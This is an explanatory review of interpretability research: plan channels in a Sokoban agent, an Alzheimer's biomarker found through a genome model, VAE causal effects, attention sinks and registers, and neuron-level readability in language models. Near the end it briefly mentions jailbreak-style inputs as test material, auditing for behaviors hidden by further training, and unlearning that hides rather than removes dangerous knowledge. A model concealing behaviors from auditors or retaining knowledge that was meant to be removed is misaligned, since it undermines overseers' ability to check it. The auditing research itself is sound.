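The agent had to find the rest of the long route itself, which is good evidence that it uses the representation to choose its moves. The "never" vectors could still be acting like walls that the agent steers around one step at a time. The decoded arrows count against this, because in the published examples they show a new route within the first few moves.

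Stronger evidence comes from the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another agent with the same architecture and found that single channels hold the plan, so no probe is needed. A channel for "right", for example, is active on the squares from which the agent intends to push a box to the right. The filters between channels extend each path by a square or so at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. In simplified form, for a box six squares to the left of its target:

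```
start            1 0 0 0 0 1
after one step   1 1 0 0 1 1
after two steps  1 1 1 1 1 1
```

Obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these values back along the path, erasing it so that another route can form. When two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until one dominates.

The researchers sorted the network's 96 channels into 59 that hold paths and 37 that don't. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also used their account to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10×10 boards. Multiplying the path-extending filters by 1.4 enabled it to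 solve a 40×40 level. They reported this for only one level, but it is the kind of weight-editing test that *Zoom In* proposed. The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no label.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared changing the channels with changing activations along probe directions. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended move 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe directions. They argue that a probe also picks up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

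Networks trained on games are not always this easy to interpret. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the reward in the video game CoinRun. The networks did well on ordinary test data but badly mispredicted rewards in unfamiliar situations. Interpretability tools showed that the networks represented the relevant features poorly, but did not show what they were computing instead.

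### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

The main way to check a claim that a neuron detects V shapes is to see whether other people agree. With biological models, researchers can also check their interpretations against independent measurements. For example, a feature in a genome model may track a quantity that laboratories have studied for years, even if the researcher didn't expect it to.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, is about Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Prima Mente, the company that made Pleiades, is a customer of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, so both companies have an interest in a positive result.

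Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to find the features that mattered most for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

They then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that most reliably separated patients from others in a group of 81 people. A simple classifier using these 11 scored 0.78 on a separate group of 25 people. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing would give 0.5. Methylation alone scored 0.55, and all the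 types of measurement together scored 0.84. The plausible ranges are 0.56 to 0.95 for length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, which overlap too much to establish that length is the better signal.

The parts of this result have different kinds of support:

- Earlier laboratory work established that certain fragment lengths have a physical meaning. DNA wraps around clusters of proteins, and 167 base pairs is the typical length of a fragment from one cluster with its connecting DNA.
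- The 25 additional people provide modest statistical evidence that fragment length predicts the diagnosis.
- That Pleiades itself relies on length is an inference from the autoencoder and the gradients. The simple classifier doesn't test this, because length could predict the disease whether or not Pleiades used it.
- No experiment has shown that the disease changes the fragments. Goodfire says the signal could instead come from a confounder or from how the data were collected.

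The last possibility would be the same kind of error in a biological model as the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on rulers. Goodfire also reports that the model's representation of length has a special shape near 167 base pairs, but it describes the curvature there as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so this finding adds little.

For now, the result is best described as a promising hypothesis, though the company's *Life Sciences* page calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The hypothesis is still useful because the model's features singled out one measurement among a great many, and larger studies can check it.

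### Editing what a model generates

Generative models produce images or other data instead of labels, so a researcher can change a number inside the network and see the effect in the output. In a variational autoencoder, for example, an encoder compresses each input into a few numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the input from them. If changing one of these numbers only moves a shape to the left, the researcher can see that the number controls the shape's horizontal position.

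In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings about variational autoencoders carry over from images to tables of data. They trained five kinds of autoencoder, three times each, on four tables and on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. Each network compressed its input to ten numbers. To measure a number's causal effect, they varied it over its normal range and averaged the change in the output.

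The normal range matters because some numbers vary more than others. An earlier version of the method moved every number from −3 to 3. If a number's standard deviation is 0.1, this pushes it 30 standard deviations from its average and overstates its usual effect about tenfold.

The clearest failure involved the β-VAE, a design meant to make each number represent one thing by penalizing the network for storing information. The table compares it with a standard autoencoder.

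| Data | Causal effect, standard | Causal effect, β-VAE | Error, standard | Error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (images) | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |
| Credit default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Wine quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Adult income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |

On the income data, changing any of the β-VAE's ten numbers had almost no effect. Roy and colleagues attribute this to how information is spread across the inputs. Neighboring pixels carry largely the same information, so a network can compress an image heavily and still reconstruct it. Columns such as income and education overlap less, and some carry much more information than others. The same compression penalty therefore removes information the network needs, which makes the reconstructions worse and leaves the numbers with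 little effect.

They also measured modularity, which is 1 if each number responds to a single group of inputs and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. It averaged 0.125 on images and 0.092 on tables. They attribute this difference to dSprites varying shape, size and position independently, while age, education and occupation are related in real people, so the network can't easily give each its own number. The difference is less convincing than the β-VAE's collapse, because assigning inputs to groups at random still gave an average modularity of 0.080, compared with 0.099 for the real groups. Most of the score therefore doesn't reflect meaningful groups.

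Another of their methods, which freezes one layer and measures how much of an input's effect disappears, failed on both images and tables. These networks have only one path from input to output, so freezing any layer blocks almost all of the effect, and the method can't distinguish between layers.

The study's title attributes the failures to tabular data, but the comparison includes only one set of images, which is artificial and has independent properties. In photographs, properties are often related. For example, cows often appear with grass. Repeating the experiment on photographs, and with weaker penalties for the β-VAE, would show whether the problem is specific to tables or occurs with any data whose properties are hard to separate.

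## What vision results have contributed to work on language models

Most people who worry about AI safety worry about language models, so the value of studying vision isn't obvious. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph (2024) introduced software for studying vision transformers and called such work crucial for safety, because advanced AI will handle more than text. Commenters on the post argued about whether vision deserves priority.

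A skeptical commenter accepted vision as a reasonable way to diversify research but objected to the word "crucial", arguing that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, hadn't yet done anything useful in any domain. To count as useful, the commenter said, a method should do some specific task better than existing methods, at least in a test setting. The commenter compared the field to fusion power. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but while nobody has a working one, the main obstacle is getting one to work, not learning to build it in a second country.

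Another commenter argued that some insights apply to all kinds of models but are easier to find in images. Impressive image models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, are tiny next to language models that do comparably impressive things. The correct output is also often known for images, while nobody knows exactly how probable the word "dog" should be after "she walked her". An image autoencoder should return its input, and researchers can check a network that stores a 3D scene against the scene itself at any point.

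The same commenter suspected that language is misleading because it seems so transparent. Researchers look for circuits that handle concepts they can already name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and not for categories that are useful to a model but have no name, which the commenter called "frobnoloids". People have few names for what they see in a picture, so researchers studying image models would have to deal with such categories.

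Joseph mostly agreed with the skeptic and said the objection might change how the project was presented. He replied to the other commenter that language may be the special case, as ordinary algebra is a special case of abstract algebra. Words already divide the world in ways people understand, and an AI with unfamiliar sensors might divide it differently. DINO, which learned from images without text, may have fewer human biases than CLIP but be harder to interpret.

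### How these arguments have held up

Of the arguments for studying vision models, the one based on their small size has held up best. InceptionV1 has about one five-thousandth as many weights as the language model in the largest neuron study of 2026, and Cammarata could retrain it at many sizes. But a small network's only advantage is that experiments on it take less computing power. Researchers can still misread it, as Cammarata now thinks they did with InceptionV1's car circuit.

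The argument from known outputs is mostly untested. It was about generators and autoencoders, but most vision research since then has studied classifiers and CLIP, and researchers don't know the ideal logits for these models any more than they do for language models. Known inputs, such as drawn curves and planted patches, have helped researchers more.

The vocabulary argument has held up worst. Vision researchers had many ready-made names to choose from and labeled neurons "cat", "car" and "dog". If Cammarata is right, those labels hid what the neurons really detect, which is V shapes and camera-facing objects. The work on AlphaZero's chess concepts is closer to what the commenter hoped for, but it's an exception. Many researchers who can't name a visual feature now ask a language model to label it.

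### From vision to language

Of the ideas from vision research, circuits carried over to language models most directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits in a language model need about as few neurons as they need sparse autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes one example, the circuit for subject–verb agreement, which makes a model write "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". It also cites earlier work that found families of neurons shared by separately trained copies of GPT-2, which is a better test of universality than most of the vision evidence.

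The idea of polysemantic neurons had a larger effect because it changed what researchers studied. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for people to understand, and trained dictionaries instead. Neurons did look hard to interpret at the time. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both results come from language models, so they would still need explaining even if everyone accepted the new reading of InceptionV1.

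Some features in language models also resemble CLIP's neurons for people and ideas. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes an Anthropic study of a language model that draws with keyboard characters and SVG, a code for line graphics. One feature was active on eyes in a face made of characters, in SVG code, and in prose in several languages. So a single feature can cover a concept across very different formats even when every input is text.

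### From language to vision

Dictionaries moved in the other direction, and the most inventive use of them skips training one on images at all. In many vision-language models, an image encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small learned map called a projector converts it into a form the language model can read. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the projector to minimize

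loss = error on the text answer + ‖*e* − SAE(*e*)‖²

where *e* is the vector for a patch inside the language model and SAE(*e*) is its reconstruction by a dictionary that had only ever seen text. The second term pushes a patch showing a dog toward vectors the dictionary can describe, so the existing label "dog" can apply to it.

With this change, the most active labels matched the contents of the image more than three times as often. How often they matched the right place depended on the image encoder. With one language model, the most active patch for a label lay on the right object 93 percent of the time for DINOv2 and 20 percent for CLIP. Subtracting the direction for an object from its patches could also stop the model from mentioning the object, and this worked 35 percent better than the best method that used only the image encoder.

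But the extra term changes the model, so the labels describe a network trained to fit them. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that image patches match text features in the middle and later layers even without that term. Kravets and colleagues found the same match in Gemma but not in Llama 3.1, so researchers can't assume that an ordinary vision-language model stores image content in a form that a text dictionary can describe.

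Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see whether the answer changes. Joseph used it on a vision transformer and found one attention head in a late layer where patching the class token changed the answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". Joseph lists as an open question whether that head determines the choice between cat and dog in other images.

Patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. In text, a researcher can create them by replacing one name with another. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, attributes the slow progress on models that combine images and text to the lack of an equally good way to alter images. Adding noise or a gray box makes an image unlike anything in the training data, which is presumably why Żukowska and colleagues painted in plausible backgrounds when they searched for circuits.

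Joseph also borrowed the logit lens, which applies a network's final classifier to vectors from earlier points in the network. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches on the cat were classified as "cat" and those on the toilet as "toilet", although training had only required one label for the whole image. The animal was first classified as a dog, then as a cat one layer later. The readings from early layers were poor. Joseph thinks those layers may use different directions from the last one, in which case the early "dog" could be an artifact of the method.

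Transcoders also moved from language models to vision, and Chatzoudis and colleagues' version could replace much of CLIP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that also holds for vision, some of the effort of training a transcoder goes into rediscovering neurons.

### What has no close counterpart in text

Feature visualization depends on changing an image gradually, and text can't be changed that way. As a substitute, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe a language model's neurons in words, then wrote new text from the descriptions. The text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Such text serves the same purpose as an optimized image and probably looks more natural, since it consists of ordinary words. It may still share a weakness of optimized images, because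 a neuron's response to an extreme input can be a poor guide to its usual role.

Rotation, which let Olah and colleagues predict weights before looking at them, has no such substitute.

Findings about language models can be hard to apply to vision models because text has an order that images lack. Each token in a typical language model can attend only to earlier tokens, while patches in a vision transformer can all attend to each other. An induction head, one of the best-known components of language models, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Joseph notes that this definition doesn't work for images, which have no "earlier" or "next", and nobody yet knows what the equivalent would be.

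### Registers and attention sinks

Researchers separately found the same odd behavior in language models and vision transformers. According to the summary in *OccamToken* (2026), Xiao and colleagues studied *attention sinks* in language models, which are tokens that attract a large share of the attention for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The sink is often the first token in the text. In vision transformers, the counterparts are background patches with unusually large vectors, where many of CLIP's global features were active. Darcet and colleagues added blank tokens, called *registers*, to the input, and the network used them instead of the background patches.

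A common explanation starts with softmax, which forces the proportions of attention to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens are irrelevant to a head and each scores 0. Softmax gives each a third of the attention, so the head outputs the average of their values, whether or not that is useful. If a fourth token has a score of 5 and a value near zero, it gets 148/151 of the attention, or 98 percent, because *e*⁵ is about 148. The head then outputs almost nothing. A model without a spare token for this purpose may use an ordinary one. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot controller, notes that the ordinary token then loses the information it carried.

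This explains the sinks better than it explains the large vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing where a language model normalizes its vectors can stop sinks and extreme activations from occurring together. Extreme activations give a token nearly the same vector in layer after layer, so that vector works like a built-in constant. Sinks bias individual attention heads toward nearby tokens. The large vectors in vision transformers seem to have a different function from either, because they hold information about the whole image, which a constant can't do.

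Vision-language models contain both an image encoder and a language model, so researchers can check whether sinks pass from one to the other. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model largely ignored the patches that had been sinks in the image encoder. It used a small set of other image tokens, which were nearly identical across images. *Mind the Spike* (2026) also treats the sinks in the two networks as having separate origins. The similarity between them is real, but it looks more like two networks solving similar problems than one shared mechanism.

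Researchers have transferred the remedy to other models more easily than the explanation. The robot controller has eight registers for each of its three cameras, twelve more blank tokens elsewhere, and a learned sink in every attention layer of its two transformers. Its designers say they chose these numbers fairly arbitrarily. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in image generators that use a language model to read their instructions, the fixed tokens that mark the chat format already act as registers and also help determine what the picture shows.

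Registers make attention maps cleaner and so more useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that registers move the sink to a known place rather than remove it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that sinks that look alike can come from different computations. High attention to the first word of a document, or to a patch of empty sky, is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the content there.

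### Do InceptionV1's clean neurons have counterparts in language models?

Cammarata's essay extends the claim about InceptionV1 to language models. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles." Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of these poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These results differ sharply from the 2023 scores, but the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed in between.

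Tigges and colleagues provided more systematic evidence in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They asked three things:

- Do weak activations matter? Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.
- How many jobs does a neuron have? They traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.
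- Do written descriptions predict anything? Given only a description, another model could tell passages that excite the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When simulated activations replaced the real ones, they undid 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.

The simulation is the most impressive of these because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The 95 percent figure is easier to reach than it sounds. Random text rarely mentions any American state, so for a neuron that detects Colorado, a description as vague as "places in the western United States" would do nearly as well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

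Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output and not only at what excites it. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, *w*, to the running total that passes through the layers. To translate *w* into words, they used a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, the method nudges the total at one layer, records how the final layer moves, and averages the result over many texts into a matrix *J*. With *U* for the weights that turn the final layer into scores for tokens, the neuron's effect on every token is

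scores = *U J w*

One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic because it is active for two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of what activates it never mentions the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

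This method asks what later layers do with the signal, as Cammarata did with the car circuit. It's a good answer to the complaint that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but a weaker test of superposition, because it can only show concepts that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues describe these concepts as a small set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If a neuron added both "John" and something with no name, the method would miss the second.

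None of this tests Cammarata's explanation that flaws in the architecture made InceptionV1 look so messy, because Tigges, Shone and their colleagues examined finished language models and didn't retrain them with different architectures. The closest experiment on a language model is partial evidence against that explanation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a language model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, and its neurons were highly monosemantic. The researchers then used the model to trace how compression produces polysemantic neurons, which fits the older view that neurons mix concepts because the model lacks room to separate them. So the finding that neurons are readable seems to carry over to language models, at least for strong activations, but the explanation of why is still a claim about one image classifier.

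### More neurons as models grow

The sparsity result also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test allowed loss to rise by up to 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The table covers the four families of dense models, which have no experts.

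| Family | Weights | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

As a share of all neurons, the numbers fall, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. Both descriptions are correct, but the count matters more to someone who wants to know why a model produced a particular word, because nobody could read descriptions of 286,000 neurons, even if each were perfect and one line long.

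Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models have a lower loss, so limiting the rise to 2.9 percent is stricter in absolute terms. A particular answer also probably depends on far fewer neurons than are needed to preserve all the model's predictions, as the small circuits for subject–verb agreement suggest.

inneratom-ai also questions the choice of a mixture-of-experts model. An expert's neurons can look selective just because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, sorting tokens with an ordinary clustering program made neurons look almost as selective. The post hasn't tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router depends less on what the token is, so the effect may be smaller there. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their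 rule, compared with the 7.8 percent they report.

### Which texts the neurons are tested on

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of texts largely decides how interpretable neurons look. The point of interpretability is to anticipate surprising behavior, so an explanation should tell us more than we would learn from reading the prompt. On ordinary text, "this neuron detects Colorado" may not. The post suggests harder material: patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, random words, strings that are known to make models misbehave, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

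The post reports no experiments, but its argument fits the two-choice experiments in vision, where people did much better on a neuron's most extreme images than on typical ones. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions are most precise for strong activations. They reply, in effect, that the model depends most on these activations. That is true on average, but it may not hold for a rare failure.

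### The skeptic's standard

By the end of 2025, some of the field had moved toward the skeptic's position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure. Nanda had also collaborated on Joseph's 2024 post.

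*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests most directly whether single neurons are useful, by comparing them with existing tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, without needing any training. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that further training had hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods in the study hide dangerous knowledge without removing it.

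The skeptic asked for methods that outperform existing ones, and the detectors and steering mostly don't, though they are easier to set up. The auditing results are more promising, because training a classifier requires examples of what it should find, which an auditor usually doesn't have. A comparable success in vision is CLIP, where switching off a few attention heads made the model less likely to misclassify images because of words printed in them, though there, too, researchers already knew what the problem was.
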